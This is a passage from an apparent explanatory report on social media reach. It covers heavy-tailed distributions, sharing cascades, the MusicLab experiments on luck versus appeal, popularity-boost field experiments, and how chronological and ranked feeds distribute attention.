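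Other results fit less well. Only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. If the reminders caused the whole difference in app use, each person who received one because of the boost used the app about 13.5% more that week, a surprisingly large response to one short video. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share for games. The researchers expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the estimated differences between these groups were too small to distinguish from chance. They also acknowledge that the reminders may have worked partly as advertising.

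The experiment measured how much people used the app and which categories they saw, but not the reach of individual posts, so it is only indirect evidence about popularity feedback. It suggests that a small change in exposure can alter a feed's recommendations for weeks, but the resulting shifts between categories were only a few per cent.

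## Why is the resulting distribution heavy-tailed?

Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest city in the United States has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town. A person's height is roughly the sum of many small influences, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve. Cities grow by a percentage of their current size, so their advantages compound into much larger differences in population.

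Selection, staged testing, popularity feedback and sharing can all multiply a post's reach. Effects that multiply tend to produce a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are far more common than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution.

Two heavy-tailed distributions come up repeatedly. Reach follows a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. It follows a power law if the share of posts that reach more than x people is proportional to

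x^(−b)

The tail exponent, b, sets how quickly large audiences become rare. Raising the minimum reach tenfold makes posts that meet it ten times rarer if b is 1, but only about three times rarer if b is 0.5. Most papers quote the density exponent, b + 1, which describes how common posts with one particular reach are.

### From appeal to reach

In the threshold model, reach grows roughly exponentially with general appeal, a:

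reach = M × e^(ca)

M is the reach of an average post, and c is about 4 when a feed shows that post to 1 viewer in 10,000. Taking logarithms gives

ln reach = ln M + ca

If appeal follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of reach follows a bell curve with standard deviation cσ, so reach is lognormal. With a σ of 0.5, mean reach is about seven times the median, and the top 1% of posts get about 36% of all reach.

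Suppose instead that appeal follows an exponential distribution, so that the share of posts with appeal above y is e^(−λy). A post reaches more than x people when its appeal is greater than ln(x ÷ M) ÷ c. The share of posts that do so is

e^(−λ ln(x ÷ M) ÷ c) = (x ÷ M)^(−λ/c)

The distribution of reach is a power law with tail exponent b = λ ÷ c. If λ and c are both 4, b is 1. Posts become exponentially rarer as appeal rises, while their reach grows exponentially, so the share of posts that exceed a given reach falls as a power of that reach.

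Neither result can hold for the posts with the greatest reach, because the exponential is accurate only for small advantages and no post can reach more people than the platform has. The real curve should therefore bend downwards at the top.

### Random percentage growth

Audiences can become very unequal even when posts are equally appealing. Suppose each post's hourly audience is equally likely to double or halve from one hour to the next. After 16 hours, the median post has its original hourly audience, but about 4% of posts have at least 256 times theirs.

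If F₁, F₂ and so on are the factors by which the audience changes, then after n hours

ln audience = ln starting audience + ln F₁ + ln F₂ + … + ln Fₙ

The logarithm of a post's audience is the sum of many independent random terms, so it approaches a bell curve, and the audience itself approaches a lognormal distribution. The spread of the logarithms grows with the square root of the number of terms, so the ratios between posts' audiences keep widening. *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* (Mitzenmacher, 2001) traces the idea to the economist Robert Gibrat, who called it the law of proportionate effect around 1930. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) cites a random-growth model of YouTube views.

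A minimum audience turns the lognormal into a power law. Mitzenmacher illustrates this with a 1953 model of incomes by the economist David Champernowne. If we apply the model to posts, each post's audience doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 at each step, but never falls below some minimum, m. Over time, the share of posts with an audience of at least x settles at m ÷ x, a power law with a tail exponent of 1. A loyal group of followers might provide such a minimum.

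### Stopping at random times

Staged testing can also produce a power law. Suppose each test has ten times the audience of the last, and a quarter of the posts in each test advance to the next. Then a quarter of all posts reach at least ten times the first audience, a sixteenth reach at least a hundred times, and a sixty-fourth reach at least a thousand times. The tail exponent is log 4 ÷ log 10, or about 0.6.

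Newman describes the general version, which he credits to Reed and Hughes. Items grow exponentially and have a fixed chance of dying in each period. Few survive for long, but those that do are very large. Staged tests would depart from this pattern if the pass rate changed between tests. It probably would change, because surviving posts are better on average and later audiences are less carefully chosen.

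Combining random growth with random stopping gives power laws at both ends, which Reed called a double Pareto distribution. Suppose the variance of the logarithm of audience size rises by 1 per unit of time, with no overall trend, and posts stop growing at a constant rate, λ. If x is the final audience as a multiple of the starting one, then for x above 1

share of posts above x = ½ × x^(−√(2λ))

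If posts grow for two units of time on average, λ is 0.5 and the tail exponent is 1. If they grow for eight units, the exponent falls to 0.5, which means the tail is much heavier.

Reach can be heavy-tailed in a sample that mixes old and new posts, even if every post is still gaining views. Mitzenmacher makes this point about income surveys, which include people at different stages of their careers. A random sample of YouTube videos similarly includes some that are a day old and others that have gathered views for years. Their combined view counts could have a power-law tail even if the counts for videos of any one age followed a lognormal distribution.

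### Yule's and Simon's growth processes

In 1925, the statistician Udny Yule used a growth process to explain why a few groups of plants contain so many species. In 1955, Herbert Simon generalized it to cities, incomes and word frequencies. The process works like the urn of tickets, except that new items keep arriving.

Suppose each new post arrives with one engagement. Before the next arrives, people add m more engagements, choosing posts in proportion to the engagements they already have. When there are t posts, they have t(m + 1) engagements between them, so a post with k engagements gains on average

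m × k ÷ (t(m + 1))

before the next arrival. Ignoring chance, a post that arrived when there were t₀ posts therefore has

k = (t ÷ t₀)^(m/(m+1))

It has more than x engagements only if t₀ was less than t × x^(−(1 + 1/m)). Because posts arrive one at a time, the share that arrived early enough is

x^(−(1 + 1/m))

With nine added engagements per new post, the tail exponent is 1.11. Newman's fuller derivation, which allows for chance, gives the same exponent and implies that 53% of posts never get a second engagement.

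The tail becomes thinner if some attention doesn't depend on popularity. In a model of the web that Mitzenmacher describes, each new page links to one existing page. The tail exponent is close to 1 when nearly all links are assigned in proportion to popularity, and 2 when half go to pages chosen at random. Pages with at least ten times as many links are about ten times rarer in the first case and a hundred times rarer in the second.

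Both models assume linear feedback and tend to give the oldest items the biggest audiences.

### Sharing as a branching process

In a branching process, each person brings in a random number of others. Let R be the average number of new viewers each viewer brings in by sharing. If 2% of viewers share a post and each share reaches 45 new people, R is 0.90.

One starting viewer brings R others on average, who bring R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total audience per starting viewer is

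1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

Expected reach is 2 when R is 0.50, 10 when R is 0.90 and 100 when R is 0.99. Raising R by 10%, from 0.90 to 0.99, multiplies expected reach by ten. If R is proportional to appeal, the elasticity of reach with respect to appeal is about 24 over this range.

If people were 5% more likely to share post B than post A, B's expected reach could be a hundred times A's, but only if R were 0.952 for A and 0.9995 for B. At more ordinary values, such as 0.50 for A and 0.525 for B, B would reach only about 5% more people.

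At R = 1, the expected total becomes infinite, although every chain still dies out eventually. Above 1, a chain can continue until it runs out of new people, but most chains may still die out early. For example, if R is 1.1 and the number of viewers each person brings follows a Poisson distribution (the pattern for counts of independent rare events), about 82% of chains do so.

A small reduction in a post's visibility can therefore have a large effect on its reach or almost none. In a simulation by Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a post reached most of a network. Making users 10% less likely to see it in their feeds barely changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely to see it cut its reach to a tenth.

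### Where the 3/2 exponent comes from

We can model a post's spread as a list of people who have seen it but have not yet decided whether to share it. The list starts with one person. Each decision removes one person and adds R others on average, and the spread ends when the list is empty. The total number of decisions is the size of the audience.

At R = 1, the length of the list has no tendency to grow or shrink. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, so its average must stay at 1. The chance that it reaches some large length N before falling to zero is therefore about 1 ÷ N. Random ups and downs largely cancel, so reaching N typically takes about N² decisions. The chance that a chain reaches more than n people is therefore proportional to

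1 ÷ √n

This is a power law with a tail exponent of 1/2 and a density exponent of 3/2. Newman derives the same exponent exactly for the time a random walk takes to return to its starting point. Under the Poisson assumption, about 8% of chains reach more than 100 people, 0.8% reach more than 10,000 and 0.08% reach more than a million, even though every post is equally likely to spread.

When R is slightly below 1, the distribution follows this power law up to roughly 2 ÷ (1 − R)² people, then falls much faster. This cutoff is about 200 people when R is 0.90 and 20,000 when R is 0.99.

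### Competition for attention

People's sharing rate is unlikely to make R exactly 1 by chance. *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (Gleeson, Ward and colleagues, 2013) shows how competition could hold R at that value. A meme here is any content that people pass on, such as a link or hashtag.

In their model, each user's screen holds one meme, and when a user reposts it, it replaces whatever is on their followers' screens. If everyone has ten followers and follows ten accounts, a meme gains screens through reposts at the same average rate as it loses them to other people's posts. The number of screens showing the meme therefore follows a fair game, which produces the 3/2 exponent.

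New memes make the balance slightly unfavourable to existing ones. If one post in 100 introduces a new meme, the average meme eventually gets 100 posts. The power law then holds up to about 18,000 posts, beyond which large totals become much rarer.

Gleeson and colleagues simplified a model from *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* (Weng and colleagues, 2012). In both models, some memes become hits and most do not, even though none is inherently better than another. Weng and colleagues found that limited attention and network structure were enough to reproduce the very unequal popularity seen in Twitter data. *Effects of Network Structure, Competition and Memory Time on Social Spreading Phenomena* reports that the balance still holds when users can remember older memes and differ in how often they post.

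These models show that differences in appeal are unnecessary for a heavy tail, but they do not show that real posts are equally appealing.

### What real sharing looks like

*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), the largest study of sharing chains, found very few long ones. It covered about a billion cascades on Twitter, mostly from July 2011 to June 2012. A cascade began when someone posted a link to a video, picture, news story or petition, and included everyone who reposted it along the chain.

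The average cascade contained 1.3 posts. If every post led to the same number of reposts on average, that average would be 0.23. About 99% of posts came from the people who started the cascades or from followers who reposted directly from them. Only about one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000.

Even the big cascades usually depended on a few large broadcasts, in which many people repost from the same account. Goel and colleagues measured this with structural virality, the average number of steps between two people in a cascade. It is about 2 if everyone reposts from a single account and rises as reposts are themselves reposted over more generations.

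| Type of content | Typical structural virality | Correlation with cascade size |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and videos | Below 3, even for cascades of 10,000 or more | About 0 |
| News | About 3 for cascades of 100, under 8 for those of 3,000 | 0.2 |
| Petitions | 7 to 8 | 0.04 |

Some large cascades spread through many small branches, while others of the same size were almost pure broadcasts.

*The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012) found a similar pattern in seven online settings, including networked games and microblogs. Chains of referrals were extremely rare, and even in the largest cascades most people were often one step from a few dominant individuals. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) found that broadcasts also dominate very large cascades on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service.

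The Twitter study counted reposts, and most people who see a post never repost it, so its 99% figure isn't a share of reach. Some chains may also have passed through email or Facebook and so looked like separate cascades, but a check using long hashtags, which rarely spread outside Twitter, gave similar results. The data predate Twitter's ranked feed, and sharing chains may matter even less where the platform recommends posts to strangers.

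### Testing the tail

Researchers once distinguished a power law from a lognormal by checking whether a log-log plot looked straight. This is a weak test, because other distributions can look straight too. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values from each of a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight.

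Clauset and colleagues recommend three steps. The first is to choose the value, x_min, above which the power law might hold, and to estimate the density exponent, α, from the n observations above it:

α = 1 + n ÷ Σ ln(x ÷ x_min)

The maximum-likelihood formula gives the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. Fitting a line to a histogram is less reliable. When Newman generated a million numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, the fitted line gave 2.26, while the formula gave 2.500.

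Next, researchers measure the largest gap between the observed curve and the fitted one. They simulate many datasets from a true power law, fit each one the same way, and see how often the simulated gap is larger. If that happens no more than 10% of the time, they reject the power law.

A power law that passes might still fit worse than another distribution, such as a lognormal, so the last step compares how probable the data are under each. The distribution that makes the data more probable fits better, but a small difference could be due to chance. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), which applied this comparison to networks, stresses that the sign of the difference alone is unreliable. When the difference is too small to rule out chance, the test favours neither distribution.

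### Why different mechanisms fit the same curve

A wide lognormal can look like a power law over several orders of magnitude. Its density exponent changes slowly with x:

local exponent = 1 + (ln x − ln median) ÷ s²

Here s is the standard deviation of the logarithms.

The random sample of English-language YouTube videos had a median of 38 views and a mean of 7,644. A lognormal with the same median and mean has an s of about 3.26. Its local exponent rises from 1.1 at 100 views to 1.5 at about 7,600 and almost 2 at a million. Someone who examined only videos with several thousand views could measure an exponent of 1.5 and mistake random growth for sharing chains at R = 1.

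That lognormal matches the sample well for a curve with only two adjustable numbers. It puts 4.4% of videos above 10,000 views and 0.09% above a million, compared with 3.7% and 0.11% in the sample. But it puts only 66% above 10 views, compared with 72% in the sample. With 33,772 videos, that difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the views are not exactly lognormal.

Exponents can still rule out some explanations. Gleeson and colleagues note that studies of YouTube views, Facebook apps, and links and hashtags on Twitter have found density exponents below 2, typically near 1.5. The Yule and Simon processes give exponents of 2 or more, so simple linear feedback does not explain those results.

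However, the billion Twitter cascades do not fit a density exponent of 1.5. Cascades with at least 1,000 posts were about 25 times rarer than those with at least 100, while sharing at R = 1 would make them only about three times rarer. The number of followers per Twitter account has a density exponent of about 2.3. If cascade sizes had the same exponent, the larger cascades would be about 20 times rarer, which is much closer to the data. Goel and colleagues' results may differ from those of other studies partly because they counted each independent posting of a link as a new cascade, while the other studies add up all posts of the same link.

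### Data that would separate them

Inferring how an audience grew is hard from its size alone and would be much easier with records of when viewers arrived and how they came to see the post.

| Mechanism | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Selection by appeal | Reach closely follows the response of a randomly chosen test audience |
| Random percentage growth | Percentage growth does not depend on current size, and posts of the same age have lognormal reach |
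| Random stopping | The power-law tail disappears when researchers compare posts that grew for the same length of time |
| Yule–Simon feedback | Among equally appealing posts, new engagement is proportional to past engagement, and older posts lead |
| Sharing near R = 1 | Large audiences come through many generations of sharing |
| Broadcasts | Large audiences come from a few accounts or directly from the platform |

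Goel and colleagues showed how useful such records can be when they simulated cascades among 25 million users. When users had similar numbers of followers and all posts were equally shareable, cascade sizes stayed close to the average. Making some posts much more shareable produced a heavy tail, but the largest cascades also had the longest chains, which was not true on Twitter. With only the sizes, the researchers might have accepted that model.

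A network with a few enormous accounts matched the data better, even when all posts were equally shareable. With R at about 0.5, it reproduced the weak link between size and structural virality and came close to the observed frequency of large cascades. It did not reproduce the full variety of shapes, and an R of 0.5 implies an average cascade of about 2 posts, compared with 1.3 in the data. Letting posts differ in shareability as well did not add the missing variety, and it made the link between size and structural virality too strong.

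Data on how popularity changes over time can also distinguish between models that produce heavy tails. *Effects of Network Structure, Competition and Memory Time on Social Spreading Phenomena* found that a model in which users remember only one meme produces a heavy tail but could not fit these data. Fitting them required a more realistic account of how long people remember what they have seen.

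## How much of a post's reach reflects its appeal, and how much is luck?

A feed can produce a heavy-tailed distribution of reach whether or not posts differ in appeal, so it is impossible to tell from the size of a hit how much of its audience came from luck. To separate luck from appeal, researchers would need to release the same post many times to similar audiences and compare the results. They cannot do this with platform records, which contain only one history for each post. An experiment that began in 2004 came close, using songs instead of posts.

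### The MusicLab experiment

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes MusicLab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of its 14,341 participants came from a site popular with teenagers. Participants chose songs from a menu of titles and band names, rated each song while it played, and could then download it for free.

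The site randomly assigned a fifth of participants to an independent group, whose menu showed nothing about other people's choices. The rest went into eight "worlds", where the menu also showed how many times each song had been downloaded in that world so far. Every song started at zero in every world, so the same songs built up eight separate download histories. Each world had about 700 people in each of two experiments.

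The researchers measured each song's appeal to this population by its share of downloads in the independent group, because members of that group could not copy one another. Downloads correspond to engagement, and the number of people who listened to a song is the closest equivalent of reach.

In the first experiment, 7,149 people saw the songs in a three-column grid, in an order randomized for each person. In the second, 7,192 people saw a single column. People in the eight worlds now saw the songs listed from most to least downloaded, while the independent group still saw them in random order.

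The counts changed which songs people tried. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that participants in the first experiment's eight worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. When the site sorted the songs, those figures were almost 50% and about 5%.

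### Inequality and unpredictability

The Gini coefficients below come from Salganik and Watts. The top songs' shares come from *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market* (Ormerod and Glass, 2009), and the differences between worlds come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

| | Experiment 1 (grid, random order) | Experiment 2 (column, sorted by downloads) |
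|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Top song's share of downloads, independent group | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Top song's share, eight worlds | 5.4% to 9.7% | 12.8% to 19.3% |
| Average difference in a song's share between two halves of the independent group | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Average difference in a song's share between two worlds | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

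If every song had been equally popular, each would have had 2.1% of the downloads. Visible download counts made success more unequal in all 16 worlds, and every world in the second experiment was more unequal than any in the first.

They also made success less predictable. A song's share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The difference was about 50% larger in the second experiment than in the first, although Salganik and Watts note that this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

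More appealing songs did better on average, and the same difference in appeal went with a larger difference in downloads among the best songs than among the others, especially in the second experiment. Rosen's superstar theory predicts this pattern, but it doesn't account for luck, and individual songs' results varied widely around the average. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that almost any other result was possible. Market share varied most from world to world for the best songs, while rank varied most for songs of middling appeal.

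These gaps are far smaller than those on a real platform. In the second experiment, the leading song had about 15% of its world's downloads on average, or 7.2 times an equal share. The independent group's favourite had 1.7 times an equal share. If the most appealing song had always led, the elasticity of downloads with respect to appeal would have been about 3.6. It didn't, so the elasticity was probably lower. Even at 3.6, a song with 5% more appeal would get only about 19% more downloads.

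### Position or popularity?

The second experiment changed the layout as well as the order, so its higher inequality can't be attributed to sorting alone. The Gini coefficient for the independent groups, which saw no counts, fell from 0.24 to 0.19 between the experiments, which suggests that layout mattered too. Salganik and Watts attribute that fall to the change from a grid to a list. Recruitment also differed, and women and girls made up 36% of participants in the first experiment and 74% in the second.

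In the sorted worlds, a popular song had both a high count and a good position. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews two later experiments that tried to separate these advantages. Hogg and Lerman found that position had twice the impact of social influence, and Abeliuk and colleagues found that ranking contributed more to unpredictability than social influence did.

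Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the original data and concluded that other people's downloads affected which songs participants tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The totals Salganik and Watts reported for the second experiment broadly support this, since 40% of listens in the eight worlds led to a download, compared with 38% in the independent group. In a third experiment, the figures were 19% and 14%. That larger gap could mean that popularity made songs seem better, or that it led people to better songs.

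If Krumme and colleagues are right, popularity feedback works mainly by changing which items people try. A feed can influence this even more than a menu can, because its users never see most of the candidate posts.

An experiment by Shulman and colleagues, described in the same review, offered only ten songs and found no evidence of social influence. Participants could try every song, so they had little need for other people's opinions. The third MusicLab experiment fits this explanation. Its 2,930 participants were older and listened to about twice as many songs each as those in the second. The songs' success was about as unequal but seemed more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening helped participants find the appealing songs.

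### How much of the result was luck?

Salganik and Watts tested how well appeal could forecast success. They added up the differences between each song's predicted and actual share of downloads. In the second experiment's worlds, predicting an equal share for every song gave a total error of 0.77. Using the independent group's shares as the prediction lowered the error to 0.65, a 16% reduction. In the third experiment, the reduction was 38%.

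Luck cannot account for all of the other 84% in the second experiment. The independent group's shares were much more even than those in the worlds, so they would have been poor forecasts even if every song had finished in order of appeal. The independent group's shares had a Gini coefficient of 0.19, so they can differ from equal shares by at most 0.38 in total. The forecast error therefore could not have fallen below 0.39, and the largest possible improvement was about 50%.

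We can also judge the role of luck by comparing how much the same song's share differed between worlds with how much different songs' shares differed within one world. In the second experiment, a song's share differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points between two worlds. The average Gini coefficient across the eight worlds was 0.51, which means that two randomly chosen songs in the same world differed by an average of 2.1 points. The same song in two worlds therefore differed about 60% as much as two songs in the same world. If appeal had made no difference, that figure would have been about 100%.

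In the independent group, the equivalent figure was about 50%, but for a different reason: with about 1,000 downloads spread over 48 songs, chance could strongly affect the results, just as it can skew a small first test of a post. This effect shrinks as more people take part. The effect of luck created by feedback may last much longer, because chance differences early on change what later participants try.

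Krumme and colleagues simulated a longer experiment with a model fitted to the data. After about 2,500 listens, the same song's success in two simulated worlds differed about 55% as much as the success of two songs in one world. After 100,000 listens, this figure had fallen to about 29%, while the Gini coefficient had risen from 0.52 to 0.69. In this model, success becomes more unequal over time but also depends more on the songs themselves.

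The songs that finished first often led early. Ormerod and Glass looked at the second experiment's eight worlds after roughly 5% of each world's downloads. In four of them, the leading song went on to finish first, and in two others the eventual winner was tied for the lead. An early lead can reflect either luck or appeal, so this pattern alone does not show that the winners were arbitrary.

Averages across worlds were much more consistent than single outcomes. Salganik and Watts calculated each song's average rank across the worlds of each experiment, and the correlation between the first and second experiments was 0.93. Participants in the third experiment had different tastes from those in the second, and the correlation between those two experiments was 0.52. One acoustic ballad finished in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight worlds but came fifth and sixth in the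 two worlds of the third.

### Reversing the charts

Salganik and Watts also tested what happens when the download counts are false. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they let 12,207 people use the music site and reversed the displayed popularity ranking, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least downloaded.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time because songs that appeared popular attracted more downloads, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The reversal also weakened the link between appeal and popularity. People downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests that the misleading counts steered them towards songs they liked less.

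The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed these data and several other experiments in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) and concluded that popularity usually moves back towards quality. An inferior option keeps its lead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as earlier people did. If 95% of earlier people chose it but only 55% of newcomers do, its lead shrinks, which weakens its influence on the next group.

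Suppose only 15% of people would choose the inferior option if they couldn't see what others chose, and everyone gives equal weight to their own taste and the option's current share of choices. When the share is 95%, the chance that the next person chooses it is halfway between 15% and 95%, or 55%. When the share falls to 75%, the chance falls to 45%. The share keeps falling towards 15%, however large the original lead. Van de Rijt also ran an experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option eventually won in every trial.

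That conclusion applies when people can easily find unpopular options. Van de Rijt excludes cases in which limited shelf space, media attention or the structure of a network hides them. A feed with few slots is such a case, because viewers cannot correct the ranking by choosing a better post if they never see it.

Borghesi and Bouchaud reached a related conclusion in *Of Songs and Men*, using a model of imitation. When imitation is weaker than a critical level, outcomes become fully predictable as the population grows. Above that level, some unpredictability remains however many people take part. Fitting the model to MusicLab, they estimated the critical level at about 0.29 and the strength of imitation at 0.17 in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second. On this estimate, a much larger version of the first experiment would have had nearly the same result in every world, while the second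 was close to the level above which luck still affects the result at any size.

### Giving random posts a head start

Field experiments have tested popularity feedback on working websites by giving randomly chosen items an early boost. Because the choice doesn't depend on appeal, any later difference between the boosted group and the rest should come from the boost or from chance.

Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, describes four such experiments by van de Rijt and three colleagues. The later results exclude the boosts themselves.

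| Site | Sample | Random boost | Later result without boost | Later result with boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new projects | A donation | 1.11 donations on average | 2.49 |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings after 14 days | 14.9 |
| Wikipedia | 521 highly productive editors | An award from the researchers | Fewer awards from other editors after a month | More awards |
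| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The donation more than doubled later donations, and the rating raised later positive ratings by about 30%. These advantages lasted to the end of each study but did not grow into anything close to a hundredfold gap.

A second Kickstarter experiment tested whether a larger boost would do more. Among projects without a boost, 32% attracted a later donation. The share was 74% when the researchers gave 1% of the funding goal through one donor, and 87% when they gave 4% through four donors, but the difference between the two boosts was not statistically significant. This measure could not show runaway growth, because it counted only whether a project received any later donation.

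The petition result may have been a false negative. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated that experiment with 400 closely matched petitions and a wider range of boosts. The more signatures they added, the more people signed afterwards. The experiments therefore show that early success helps, but they differ in how quickly the benefit of a larger boost tapers off.

Votes on a ranked discussion site are closer to engagement on a feed. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly changed the initial ratings of comments on a news site. The site worked much like Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *how online ratings affect your judgment*. A false up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely, and the advantage accumulated until final scores were 25% higher on average.

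False down-votes had no overall effect in the long run. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people followed the negative rating while others corrected it, and the two responses cancelled out. The researchers found that the manipulated votes both drew more people into voting and changed people's opinions. This differs from Krumme and colleagues' finding for music, perhaps because judging a comment while its score is visible is different from deciding whether to keep a song.

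All these results are averages. A boost that raises the average score by 25% might add a little to every comment or a lot to a few, and only the second would help explain very large hits.

### Can stars arise without talent?

In 1985, the economist Moshe Adler argued that stars could emerge among performers of equal talent. People enjoy an artist's work more as they learn about it, and they learn partly by talking to others who know it. Those conversations are easier to find if the artist already has many fans. So if chance gives one of several equally good singers a few more fans, new listeners have a reason to pick that singer, and the lead grows.

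Adler's theory explains how large differences in success could occur without differences in talent, but not how often this happens. MusicLab did not test the benefit of sharing a favourite with other fans, because participants did not talk to one another on the site. Some songs also consistently outperformed others in MusicLab, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that talent is irrelevant.

Greg Stoddard found a closer connection between popularity and quality in his 2015 study of Reddit and Hacker News, two sites where users vote on links. He defined an article's quality as the relative number of votes it would receive if the site showed every article to the same number of people without bias. He estimated quality from how votes arrived over time, and the more popular articles generally had higher estimates.

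Stoddard studied real sites, where he could not repeat the process by which articles became popular, so his conclusion depends on how well the statistical model separated quality from visibility. The MusicLab researchers could repeat the process with the same songs, but they used only 48. The two results are compatible because popularity can follow quality across a large collection of articles even when similar articles differ widely in popularity.

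### How much weight should a ranking give popularity?

Popularity reflects both what earlier users liked and who happened to arrive first. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, modelled this with 1,000 items. Each has a quality, q, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and all start equally popular.

At each step, somebody selects one item. With probability 1 − β, they choose by quality:

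chance of choosing an item ∝ q

With probability β, they choose by popularity rank alone:

chance of choosing an item ∝ rank^(−α)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". β is the weight on popularity, and α sets how strongly popularity-based choices favour the top of the ranking. When α is 0, every rank is equally likely to be chosen. When α is 1, the top item gets about 13% of these choices, and when α is 3 it gets about 83%.

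If people choose only by quality, the average quality of their selections is two-thirds rather than 1, because they still choose weaker items fairly often. If they choose only by popularity, the average falls to one-half, the same as if they chose at random.

Ciampaglia and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 100 million selections each for every setting. At an α of about 1, average quality was highest when roughly 30% of choices followed popularity. Choices based on quality moved good items up the ranking, where choices based on popularity brought them more attention. If the best item held first place at these settings, it would get about 4% of all selections, compared with 0.2% if people chose only by quality.

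When popularity had a much heavier weight, early accidents could put weaker items at the top and keep them there. When α was well below 1, popularity was too spread out to help good items, so any weight on it lowered average quality. When α was 3, attention settled on a few leaders too early, and the best weight was again zero. A moderate weight therefore helped only in a narrow range of α.

Gaeta and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. In their model, a mild bias towards popular items made it hard for quality to emerge, while a stronger bias could produce a correct ranking. The results probably differ because their users always pick the best item they inspect, whereas users in Ciampaglia's model ignore quality when they choose by popularity. When Gaeta and colleagues added users who choose the most popular item, the correct ranking became harder to reach, and with enough of these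 users it became impossible.

Whether popularity helps good posts therefore depends partly on whether viewers still judge a post after the feed shows it to them.

Van Hentenryck and colleagues argue that social influence doesn't have to make a market unpredictable, because in their model the best product wins when the site ranks by quality. A feed, however, has to learn a new post's quality before it can rank that way.

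### Good odds and uncertain outcomes

Appeal can strongly affect a post's chances even when nobody can predict its reach. Suppose luck follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of ten. This figure is invented, and it assumes much more luck than there was in MusicLab. A post whose appeal gives it ten times the median reach of another will still reach more people than the other about 76% of the time.

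The share of the variation in reach that appeal explains depends on which posts are compared, even when the feed and the amount of luck stay the same. In a varied collection where differences in appeal change median reach by a typical factor of ten, the same factor as luck, appeal explains half of the variation in the logarithm of reach. Among posts of similar quality, where the factor for appeal is only about 1.26, it explains 1%. Stoddard's articles may have been more like the varied collection, and MusicLab's songs, which the independent group liked to fairly similar degrees, more like the posts of similar quality.

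Luck also matters less over many posts. If one creator's posts have twice the median reach of another's, a post by the first will reach more people than a post by the second only 58% of the time. If luck is independent from post to post, the first creator's typical reach over 100 posts each will be higher about 98% of the time.

With this much luck, two equally appealing posts would differ in reach by a factor of 100 or more about 16% of the time. If post A has a like rate of 4.0% and post B has one of 4.2%, an elasticity of 3.6 would make B's median reach about 1.19 times A's. B would reach at least 100 times as many people as A about 9% of the time, and the reverse would happen about 7% of the time.

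## Do ranked feeds concentrate attention more than the alternatives?

The answer depends on the alternative, which is usually a chronological feed that shows the newest posts first. Such a feed can include everyone's posts or only those from accounts the viewer follows, and the two versions distribute attention very differently.

### What a chronological feed rewards

Reach is unequal even in a chronological feed, which doesn't rank posts by appeal. If every account posted equally often and every follower saw every post, an account's impressions would be proportional to its follower count. Zhu and Lerman (2016), in *Attention Inequality in Social Media*, found that the top 20% of Twitter users had more than 96% of all followers. Under these assumptions, they would also get more than 96% of the impressions.

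Chronological feeds also favor accounts that post more often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed by making each followed account's visibility proportional to how much it posts. In this model, an account that posts ten times a day gets ten times the exposure of one that posts once, regardless of how good the posts are.

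Engagement was already extremely unequal across accounts before Twitter introduced its ranked feed. In Zhu and Lerman's data from that period, the top 20% of users had 93% of retweets and mentions.

### Six ranking rules on one simulated platform

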